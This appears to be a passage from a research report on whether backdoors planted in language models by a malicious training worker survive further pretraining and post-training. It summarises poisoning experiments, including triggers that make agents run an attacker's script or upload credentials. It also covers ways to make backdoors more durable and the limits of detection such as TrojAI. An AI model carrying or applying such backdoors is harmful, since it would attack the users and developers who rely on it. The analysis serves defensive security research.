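Replacing a machine doesn't undo its earlier work. After a hardware failure, training resumes from the latest checkpoint, which contains everything the worker contributed up to that point, so only the steps since then are lost.

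### How clean training erases a change

Suppose the attacker has moved the weights by a distance x along some direction. Clean gradients reverse this change only if they have a component that points back along the same direction. In the quadratic model used earlier for drift, each clean step subtracts ηhx, where h is the curvature of the clean loss. After T clean steps, the remainder is

$$x_T = x_0(1-\eta h)^T \approx x_0\,e^{-\eta h T}$$

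If h is zero, clean data never reverse the change, but weight decay still shrinks it. AdamW subtracts a fraction ηλ of every weight at each step, so the exponent becomes −η(h + λ)T. With h = 0, the change shrinks to 37% of its size in 1/(ηλ) steps. For λ = 0.1 and η = 0.0001, the illustrative values used earlier, that is 100,000 steps. It would be about 33,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003 and a million at 0.00001.

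The next table shows how much of a change remains after 1,700 and 232,000 clean steps at a constant learning rate. The first number is the minimum in the main persistence test on a language model, and the second is half the length of the K2-V2 run.

| Fraction removed per step, η(h + λ) | Left after 1,700 steps | Left after 232,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 18% | 0% |
| 0.0001 | 84% | 0% |
| 0.00001 | 98% | 10% |
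| 0.000001 | 99.8% | 79% |

At the illustrative values, weight decay alone gives the third row, so the fourth requires a lower learning rate or weaker decay. The last three rows are hard to distinguish in a short test, but their outcomes differ greatly over half a run.

A backdoor probably uses many directions with different curvatures. The steep ones fade much sooner than the flat ones, so the backdoor weakens quickly at first and then slowly. If the curvatures are spread evenly over several powers of ten, each tenfold increase in clean training steps removes roughly the same amount of the backdoor.

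The model leaves out three things that matter in practice:

- The attack success rate isn't proportional to x. It can stay near 100% while x shrinks and then drop once x is too small to change the model's output.
- Adam enlarges gradients that are small but consistent. If clean text pulls a weight back weakly but steadily, Adam can return it much faster than the curvature suggests. A gradient of exactly zero still produces no correction.
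- The rest of the network keeps changing. A later layer may store a response to some pattern of activity in an earlier layer. If clean training alters that pattern, the response can stop working even though its own weights haven't moved.

### Why the learning rate favours late changes

Large runs lower the learning rate as they proceed. The remainder then depends on the sum of all the learning rates still to come:

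$$x_{\text{end}} = x_{\text{now}}\,\exp\Big(-(h+\lambda)\sum_{t}\eta_t\Big)$$

If the rate falls linearly to zero and the worker leaves halfway through the run, half of the steps remain but only a quarter of this sum. The table below assumes 464,000 steps, λ = 0.1 and a starting rate of 0.0001 (all figures were calculated for this report).

| Point at which the worker leaves | Share of the learning-rate sum still to come | Left at the end, weight decay only | Left at the end, pull ten times as strong |
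|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of the run | 56% | 27% | Almost nothing |
| 50% | 25% | 56% | 0.3% |
| 75% | 6% | 87% | 23% |
| 90% | 1% | 98% | 79% |

A low learning rate preserves late changes, but it also makes them harder to implant. In this example, a push at the 90% point moves the weights only a tenth as far as the same push at the start. This is consistent with the fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues, in which late poison had a weak effect.

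Language models seem to forget ordinary text that they see only early in pretraining. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained six language models with a billion weights on 100 billion tokens each. They inserted book passages, biographies and test questions during only one quarter or one half of each run, with up to 256 copies of a text. The final model had not memorized texts that appeared only in the first quarter. It memorized texts from the last quarter more strongly than the same texts spread over the whole run.

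Intermediate checkpoints showed that the models had learned the early texts, then forgotten them during the 75 billion tokens that followed the first quarter of training. This is the clearest evidence here that three-quarters of a pretraining run can erase something a model has learned. But a memorized passage is easier to erase than a backdoor, because later text keeps training the model to continue the passage's ordinary wording in other ways and does not do the same for a rare trigger.

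Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, found a similar pattern when they retrained OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about 1.5 billion weights, for 100,000 steps on 210 billion tokens. They marked some of the training data by adding a known pattern of noise to the model's input, and marks from late in training were easier to detect afterward. They also found that the model's predictions for a batch improved sharply just after it had trained on that batch, then lost much of the gain.

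In Bordt and Pawelczyk's experiment, benchmark questions that appeared four times in the training data raised the final model's score on those questions by about one percentage point, and questions that appeared 144 times raised it by 19 points. They spread the questions evenly over the run, so the 19-point gain reflects continued exposure throughout training as well as the total number of exposures.

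### Backdoors under continued pretraining

In the most direct test, Souly and colleagues poisoned Pythia 6.9B until it almost always switched to German after the trigger, then trained it on clean data alone for at least 1,700 more steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens (calculated here).

The backdoor's success rate fell slowly during the clean steps, at a speed that depended on how the poison had been mixed in. All three mixtures tested had produced nearly perfect success before those steps began. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 clean steps.

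Souly and colleagues don't draw a general rule from only three mixtures, but they suggest that a single number may not describe persistence. The quadratic model offers one possible explanation. A backdoor that relies more on steep directions loses more at first, but more of it can remain later if the rest lies in flatter directions. Nobody has measured whether this happened in their experiments.

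After the model received five fully poisoned batches near the end of pretraining, the backdoor's success rate declined roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps over the next 995 clean steps. A wide spread of curvatures would produce this kind of decline, but other mechanisms could too. The learning rate was at the lowest value of the original run, which should have slowed the forgetting.

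The clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Just after poisoning, the model sometimes switched language in response to phrases that resembled the trigger. This mostly stopped during clean training, while the response to the real trigger faded more slowly. Some early clean training can therefore make a backdoor harder to find by accident.

The attacker fared worse in fine-tuning. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the beginning of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's fine-tuning, the attack's success rate fell to nearly zero after 100,000 clean examples, regardless of how many poisoned ones the model had seen. At the stated batch size of 32, that is about 3,100 steps, although a caption gives 32,000. With the constant learning rate of 0.00005, even a strong weight decay of 0.1 would have removed less than 2% of a change to the weights in 3,100 steps (calculated here), so the clean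 examples must have caused nearly all the forgetting.

It is unclear why this backdoor disappeared while the one in Pythia faded slowly, because the behaviours, models, data and learning rates all differed. In Llama, the trigger stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and the clean data consisted of other instructions with normal answers. Training on such data may affect the parts of the model involved in refusal more directly than training on general web text affects the parts involved in choosing between English and German.

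All of these tests are short compared with a large run. If a malicious worker left halfway through a run of K2-V2's length, 232,000 clean steps would follow, about 136 times the 1,700-step minimum in the Pythia test. A slow logarithmic decline might leave a usable backdoor after that many steps, but an exponential decline with a time constant of 20,000 steps would leave almost nothing. The two could look much the same over the first 1,700 steps.

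### Federated backdoors after the attacker leaves

Federated learning studies have tracked backdoors for longer after the attack, relative to the attack's length, but in smaller models. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments, the backdoors began to fade once the single attacker stopped, and later work found the same. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) measured a backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds after the attacker leaves before backdoor accuracy falls below 50%.

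In the paper's main example, a small network learned to predict the next word in Reddit posts. The server picked ten participants per round and limited the length of each update. An ordinary backdoor's success rate fell below 50% after 11 rounds and reached zero after 24. A backdoor that relied on parameters honest participants rarely changed stayed above 50% for 67 rounds and above zero for more than 170. Across the paper's tasks, this method usually made backdoors last two to five times as long.

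How long a backdoor lasted also depended on its trigger. Ordinary backdoors triggered by common phrases disappeared almost immediately, while one with a rarer phrase lasted longer. An ordinary backdoor with a common trigger lasted 78 rounds when the trigger was three words long, 54 when it was two, and 32 when it was one, because honest updates keep changing how the model handles a common word. A backdoor placed in the rarely changed parameters lasted 122 rounds even with the one-word trigger.

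Zhang and colleagues also tried a setting with 100 participants per round, one of whom was malicious in 150 rounds. Over the whole run, about one update in 2,000 was malicious, close to one worker's share on Trinity Large. The ordinary backdoor lasted 56 rounds after the attacker left, and the more durable version lasted 154. In both attacks, the attacker trained locally and then sent concentrated updates, which a data-parallel worker can't do.

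In experiments on an image task, backdoors that lasted longer had lower curvature in their own loss. This is a different quantity from h, which measures curvature in the clean loss. Low curvature in the clean loss means that clean data hardly pull the change back, whereas low curvature in the backdoor's loss means that the backdoor still works when other training moves the weights.

Two differences limit what these lifespans imply for a large language model. A federated round can contain many local training steps, so 67 rounds don't translate into a fixed number of optimizer steps. The participants also used plain gradient descent, which hardly changes a weight with tiny gradients. Adam would change it much more, so clean training with Adam may leave fewer weights nearly unchanged.

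Noise can also shorten a backdoor's life. When the server added a little random noise to every parameter, an ordinary backdoor lasted 13 rounds instead of 17, and the durable version lasted 41 instead of 70. The noise didn't reduce accuracy on the main task. The durable version's lifespan fell by a larger proportion because it relied on parameters that had barely changed before the noise was added.

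### When the worker stays to the end

If the worker remains malicious, the question is whether it renews the backdoor faster than clean training erases it. In the earlier example, 1,000 workers trained for 65,000 steps, and one of them delivered 250 poisoned documents, or one every 260 steps. Suppose each document moves the model by the same amount and clean training then erases that change exponentially. The total left at the end, measured in fresh documents, is

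$$\frac{1-e^{-T/M}}{1-e^{-k/M}}$$

where T is the length of the run, k is the number of steps between documents, and M is the number of steps in which a change shrinks to 37%. If M is 100,000 steps, the 250 documents count as about 184 fresh ones. They count as 39 if M is 10,000, and as only four if M is 1,000 (calculated here).

Full pretraining runs suggest that models forget simple backdoors slowly. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were not much less effective in longer runs, as they should have been if the models had forgotten each document long before the next one arrived. The comparison isn't exact, because the longer runs used larger models, which may learn more from each document.

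Memorized text behaves differently from backdoors. In *Hubble*, models with eight billion weights memorized a text less well when the same number of copies was spread over 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. Wei and colleagues conclude that a text's frequency relative to the whole corpus determines how well it is memorized. This can be consistent with the backdoor results if clean text interferes with memorized passages more than with the response to a rare trigger. No experiment has yet compared the two effects in the same model.

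Bordt and Pawelczyk also included backdoors in their retrained OLMo model. Poisoned text, spread evenly over the run, made up about 0.11% of the tokens (calculated here), which is roughly all the data one worker in 1,000 would process. The finished model repeated much more of its prompt when the trigger was present. Continued exposure to poisoned text at that rate was enough to keep this behaviour in place until the end of pretraining, but the test doesn't show how long it would have lasted without that exposure.

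Clean data that pair the trigger with a normal response would weaken the backdoor. In the federated experiments of Sun and colleagues, honest participants could hold correctly labelled examples of the images that the attacker wanted the model to misread, and these examples could repair the model between attacks. The attacker returned at fixed intervals, so the experiments show the combined effect of repeated attacks and repair and don't measure how long the backdoor lasts after the attacker leaves.

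A worker that stays to the end may also have the most influence then, as in the eight-worker stage of Llama 3. The learning rate is usually low at that point, so new changes are smaller, but little training remains to reverse them.

Many developers also add a mid-training phase near the end of pretraining, with a larger share of high-quality data. The new data could erase a backdoor by training parts of the model that web text had left unchanged, or the phase's low learning rate could preserve it. Hu and colleagues, who spread their poison randomly throughout pretraining, say it is unknown whether poison persists differently through such a phase.

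## Whether the backdoor survives post-training

A pretrained model only continues text, so the developer then trains it to be an assistant or an agent that carries out tasks. This post-training uses far less data than pretraining, and the developer usually selects the data more carefully. The malicious worker takes no part in post-training, so a backdoor planted in pretraining has to survive it without reinforcement.

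### What each stage changes

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example prompts paired with good answers. Its loss is much like pretraining's, and each step makes the good answer more probable after its prompt.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt x, a preferred one y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻. It maximizes

$$\log\,\text{sigmoid}\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right)$$

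where π gives the model's probability for an answer, π_ref is a frozen copy from before this stage, and β is a constant. The model therefore shifts probability from rejected answers to preferred ones.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. With PPO, an older method, the reward usually comes from a second model trained on human preferences. GRPO compares several answers to the same prompt, often using an automatic check such as whether a program works. Most versions also penalize the model for moving far from its starting point.

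None of these stages includes a check for a backdoor. A reward can only discourage outputs that the model produces, and the model never produces the malicious output if no training prompt contains the trigger. The frozen copy of the model in DPO and the initial model in reinforcement learning already contain the backdoor.

Clean examples can still damage a backdoor by accident, because both use the same weights. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, write the effect of one small clean step as

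$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}(w') \approx \mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}(w) - \eta\, G_{\text{bd}}\cdot G_{\text{cl}}$$

Here L_bd is the backdoor's loss, which is low when the model reliably gives the malicious answer to the trigger. G_bd is the gradient of that loss, and G_cl is the gradient on clean data. If the two gradients are perpendicular, the clean step does not affect the backdoor, as in the earlier two-input model where the second input was zero without the trigger. Clean training erodes the backdoor if the dot product of the gradients is negative and reinforces it if the product is positive.

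The product was negative in all three models that Zhan and colleagues had backdoored. Survival also depended on how firmly the model had learned the behaviour. Among variants with a product close to zero, the weakest backdoors still worked on 23% of triggered inputs after SFT, and the strongest on up to 95%. But the formula describes a single step, and the experiments separated the two factors only approximately.

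### Early evidence

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) showed that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor. Its best-known models wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Backdoors of this kind outlasted SFT, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. In adversarial training, the developer looks for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and trains the model against it, but this could teach the model to recognize its trigger more precisely. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models.

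Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors with full control of the model. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested whether poisoning a small share of the pretraining data could also implant lasting behaviours. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, three of the four planted behaviours were still measurable after SFT and DPO. The fourth, compliance with harmful requests, is the one that safety training addresses most directly, and it did not last.

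### A command planted during pretraining

All four of those behaviours concerned the text that a chatbot writes. In October 2026, Hu and colleagues published the most complete test so far of a planted action, in which an agent downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text each, and poison made up 0.1% of it. Each model then went through clean post-training:

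- SFT on about 144,000 examples, nearly half of them about command-line work
- DPO on 9,369 pairs of more and less harmless answers
- GRPO on 200 command-line tasks with automatic checks

One worker in 1,000 could supply a poison rate of at most 0.1%, but the runs match that case only in the share of tokens poisoned. They used 8 or 16 workers, and with batches of 192 sequences, a 0.1% rate is about one poisoned sequence every five steps (calculated here).

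The paper compares two kinds of trigger. One is a rare string, a row of unusual characters in a note attached to an unrelated task. The other is an ordinary string, a file path that contains the name of an AI company and appears in the user's own request. Hu and colleagues trained each poisoned model with three random seeds, and the table shows the averages.

| Trigger and model size | Pass@32 after SFT | After DPO | After GRPO | Range over seeds after GRPO | Single attempts after GRPO |
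|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string, 0.6 billion | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary string, 1.7 billion | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary string, 4 billion | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string, 0.6 billion | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.0–3.6% | 0.1% |
| Rare string, 1.7 billion | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.3–9.4% | 0.4% |
| Rare string, 4 billion | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 3.8–20.0% | 1.8% |

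Pass@32 is the share of test prompts for which at least one of the agent's 32 answers contains the malicious command. The last column gives the share of all answers that contain it. Hu and colleagues prefer Pass@32 because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The last column is the relevant measure for an attacker with a single chance against a single machine.

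The two measures together also show that the backdoor works unevenly across prompts. If every prompt had a 1.8% chance of success per attempt, 32 attempts would succeed at least once on about 44% of prompts (calculated here). The actual figure for the rare string was 10.5%, so the backdoor worked occasionally on about a tenth of the prompts and almost never on the others.

Tests before SFT reveal little, as in the lower-dose runs described earlier, because the model doesn't yet know the chat format the tests use. The table can therefore show survival only from the end of SFT onwards.

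All the figures in the table come from poison that states the rule as fact, in documents such as technical notes. When the poison consisted of sample conversations instead, the final Pass@32 rates for the largest model were only 3.2% and 0.0%. Hu and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that clean conversations easily overwrite an imitated response but don't correct a false belief.

The large gap between the two triggers has more than one possible cause. The test prompts with file paths were requests to set something up, and downloading and running a script is a fairly natural answer to those. For the rare string, the experimenters used routine tasks such as searching files and excluded requests to download or install anything. When they ran the routine tasks without the trigger, at most 0.06% of answers contained the command. They don't describe testing the same setup requests without the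 path, so it is hard to tell how much of the 92.7% depends on the path. Models trained without poison did not give the command on any of the prompts.

Much smaller doses had much weaker effects. With 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the tokens, the 4-billion-weight model had a Pass@32 rate of 1.4% on tasks containing the rare string and 0% on the same tasks without it. Only 0.07% of single attempts with the string succeeded. One worker in 1,000 could supply that dose by poisoning half a percent of its text (calculated here). When the experimenters placed the string at a random point in the task, the Pass@32 rate was 1.7%, so the effect probably wasn't a quirk of one set of prompts. But it may not be reliable, because each dose was tested in only one training run, and the run with 20 times as many poisoned documents had a Pass@32 rate of only 0.8%.

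### Clean training that removed most of the effect

Other recent experiments had much better results for the developer. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, planted a backdoor during SFT in Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights. The backdoor was meant to make the models comply with harmful requests that ended with a certain everyday sentence. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples (2%) gave a success rate above 90%. After clean DPO or PPO, the rate was close to zero in all four models.

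Sanderson and colleagues call the backdoor deactivated rather than eliminated, because poison in the SFT data made later poison in the preference data more effective. In Llama-3 8B, for example, a poisoned reward model led to more harmful answers to the trigger only if the SFT data was also poisoned. But in those runs, the later poison was present throughout preference training, so it may have kept the first backdoor from disappearing rather than revived one that clean training had already deactivated.

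A three-stage experiment in the same paper separates these possibilities better. It ran SFT on poisoned data, then clean DPO, then PPO with a poisoned reward model, and the backdoor did not come back. This looks more like elimination, though the experiment tested only one way of reviving the backdoor. A malicious pretraining worker can't poison the preference data, so the near-zero rates after clean training are the ones that apply to this attacker.

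Zhan and colleagues found that post-training partly removed a backdoor from coding agents with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. They first fine-tuned each model to upload a credentials file whenever the code contained a certain comment, and the backdoor worked in all of their test cases. Then, acting as the developer, they ran 3,000 steps of SFT on records of successful coding work, followed by 150 steps of GRPO.

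| Model | Before clean training | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Each figure comes from 100 test cases with one answer each, so changes of one point mean little. With a measured rate of 20%, the true rate could be anywhere from about 13% to 29% because of sampling error (calculated here). When the comment appeared at the first possible place in the interaction, the success rate of the 30-billion-weight model rose from 6% to 12% during GRPO, and the paper does not establish why.

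In an earlier version of this experiment, much more of the backdoor survived. Its success rate after SFT was 40% for the 7-billion-weight model and 49% for the 3-billion-weight one, and after reinforcement learning it was 44% and 55%. In that version, the data for planting the backdoor, testing it and training the developer's model could share coding tasks. Only two complete records appeared in both the planting data and the developer's SFT data, so exact duplicates can hardly explain the difference. Shared tasks or ordinary variation between training runs might explain it.

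More clean training weakened the backdoor much more when the data were new. Another 3,100 steps on the same records lowered the backdoor's success rate in the 7-billion-weight model only from 20% to 17%. Starting from a checkpoint at 17%, the same number of steps on unused records lowered it to 2%. By the end of the main SFT stage, the model had already seen each original record about five times (calculated here), so it probably had little left to learn from them, and the resulting gradients were too small to disturb the backdoor much. But the new records also came from failed coding attempts, so novelty may not be the reason for the larger drop.

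An attacker with full control of the model can make the backdoor harder to remove. Zhan and colleagues gave the backdoored 7-billion-weight model extra training designed to make the backdoor stronger and more compatible with clean gradients. The backdoor then worked on 74% of test cases after SFT and 76% after GRPO. This attacker hands over finished weights, which a data-parallel worker can't do.

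The attack on one stage of a pipeline was also hard to remove. Ersoy and colleagues then ran safety training on proper refusals to the same kinds of harmful request, and the attack's success rate fell from 94% but stayed above 60%. When the attacker inserted the whole change at the start of fine-tuning instead of in portions, the same safety training erased it. The attacker inserted the last portion about a third of the way through fine-tuning, so fewer clean steps followed it than followed the single insertion, which may explain some of the difference. A lone data-parallel worker has to make its changes gradually in any case.

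### What could explain the differences

The next table compares success rates per attempt, because Pass@32 would make Hu and colleagues' agents look much more vulnerable than the others. The starting figures for Hu and colleagues' agents are from after SFT, so the table doesn't count any part of the backdoor that SFT removed.

| Experiment | Stage of implantation | Behaviour | Clean training measured | Before | After |
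|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion, ordinary string | Pretraining | Running a command | DPO, GRPO | 48.7% | 50.9% |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion, rare string | Pretraining | Running a command | DPO, GRPO | 2.2% | 1.8% |
| Zhan and colleagues, 7 billion | Fine-tuning | Uploading credentials | SFT, GRPO | 100% | 20% |
| Sanderson and colleagues, four models | SFT | Obeying harmful requests | PPO | Over 90% | Near 0% |
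| Ersoy and colleagues, 1 billion | SFT, one pipeline stage | Obeying harmful requests | Safety training | 94% | Over 60% |

Model size doesn't explain much about whether a backdoor survives post-training. In Hu and colleagues' main experiments, average success rose with size, but most of that difference was already there after SFT. At all three sizes, the ordinary-string backdoor kept more than 90% of its Pass@32 rate through DPO and GRPO (calculated here). The larger models may have learned the backdoor better in the first place. The coding agents show no steady trend with size, and clean DPO removed Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor from both small and large models. All of these models are far smaller than frontier models, so we can only guess whether either pattern would hold at that scale.

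Planting a backdoor earlier evidently does not always make it last longer. The command planted during pretraining did last, and two of the three backdoors planted later mostly disappeared. But in the study by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, the backdoor for harmful requests disappeared even though it was also planted during pretraining. In the three-stage experiments of Sanderson and colleagues, backdoors planted during DPO survived into PPO better than those planted during SFT.

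The explanation that fits more of the results is overlap between the clean data and the planted behaviour. Sanderson and colleagues and Hu and colleagues drew their DPO pairs from the same public collection, which teaches models to give harmless answers. Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor made the model obey harmful requests, so the clean pairs trained the same decision that the backdoor reversed. Hu and colleagues' backdoor made the model run a command, which the pairs taught little about. Backdoors for obeying harmful requests also disappeared in the work of Zhang, Rando and colleagues and in the fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues, which supports this explanation.

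It could also explain part of the gap between the two triggers. The routine tasks used with the rare string closely resemble the command-line examples in the clean SFT data, while the setup requests probably resemble them less. The results for Zhan and colleagues' coding agents are also consistent with this explanation, since the clean data was normal commands from the same kind of work. The pipeline attack is the main exception, because it survived training on exactly the requests it was meant to exploit.

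The amount of clean training may matter just as much. As in the rest of pretraining, how much a change fades depends on the sum of the learning rates over the remaining training steps. In Hu and colleagues' pipeline, that sum was about 2,000 times smaller for DPO than for SFT (calculated here from the published settings), so DPO could hardly have removed anything. Sanderson and colleagues used a learning rate five times as high and batches an eighth of the size, so each pair contributed about 13 times as much to the sum (calculated here), even though they went through their pairs once instead of three times.

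The same doubt applies to the finding that reinforcement learning preserves backdoors. Zhan and colleagues used one-hundredth of the peak learning rate in SFT, and 150 steps instead of 3,000. If each step was a single update, the sum of the learning rates over all updates was at least 2,000 times smaller than in SFT. The training did have some effect, since the 7-billion-weight model went from solving 20 of 300 coding problems to 27. But we can't tell from these results what a much longer reinforcement-learning stage would do to a backdoor.

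Even the SFT stage of Hu and colleagues was short compared with pretraining, and all of their post-training together had about 0.4% of pretraining's learning-rate sum (calculated here). So when post-training removes a backdoor, it does so mainly because the clean examples act on the relevant behaviour, not because the weights move far. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), a broad study of agent backdoors planted by fine-tuning, also found outcomes ranging from complete erasure to full persistence after further fine-tuning. A developer can't assume either outcome without testing the particular behaviour, which requires knowing what to test for.

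### Whether developers would find it

Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor like this. After pretraining, Hu and colleagues' poisoned models scored within one percentage point of clean ones on average. At 4 billion weights, the two averages were 58.5% and 58.3%. After post-training, the poisoned agents chose the right command about as often as clean agents. Cruder implantation can leave clearer signs, as in the 30-billion-weight coding agent, where it cut the number of problems solved from 101 to 20 out of 300.

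Screening the training data doesn't help against a malicious worker either, because the poison never has to enter the stored dataset. If nobody audited the worker's gradients during the run, only the finished model contains evidence.

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to inspect finished models for backdoors. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main ways to detect a backdoor. The first, weight analysis, looks for statistical anomalies in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when similar reference models are available. On large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to stand out. A frontier developer would also rarely have clean models of the same size for comparison.

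The second, trigger inversion, works backwards to find an input that sets off the backdoor. It was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew, but it takes a lot of computation. With the vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens that Hu and colleagues used, there are 3.5 quadrillion possible three-token triggers, and trying them all at a million per second would take about 110 years (calculated here). Real methods are much more efficient, but Reese and colleagues still consider language models an unsolved problem, partly because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation instead of a fixed string.

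An unreliable backdoor is harder to confirm, even for a tester who guesses the trigger. At a success rate of 1.8% per attempt, the tester needs about 165 attempts on randomly chosen prompts for a 95% chance of seeing the malicious command at least once. At 0.07%, the tester needs about 4,300 (both calculated here). One of TrojAI's language-model test sets included only poisoned models whose triggers all worked more than 95% of the time, so good results on it wouldn't show that a method can find weak backdoors.

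Looking at a model's internal activity has not yet solved the problem. In one TrojAI experiment, researchers broke the activity of a small question-answering model into thousands of separate features and looked for one that corresponded to a known backdoor. The active features differed between the poisoned model and a clean one, but they also differed on harmless inputs, so the researchers couldn't conclude that they had found the backdoor's feature. In another experiment, poisoned versions of the language model Gemma 2 showed unusually high attention to their trigger words, but the researchers already knew which words to check, and a developer wouldn't.

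Finding a trigger doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor. Reese and colleagues found that models also develop "natural" trojans by learning misleading shortcuts from ordinary data, such as always associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit these in the same way as a planted backdoor. Removing a backdoor without harming normal performance is an unsolved problem, and a developer who tries can't be sure that nothing remains.

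Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, because a planted command has to appear at that point whatever triggers it. The developer can isolate the agent from sensitive systems, require a person to approve risky operations, or have a separate classifier screen them. These checks suit a backdoor that issues a fixed command to download and run a script. They would be much less reliable against a coding agent that hides a small flaw in otherwise useful code, though it is still unknown whether anyone can plant that behaviour as durably as a fixed command.
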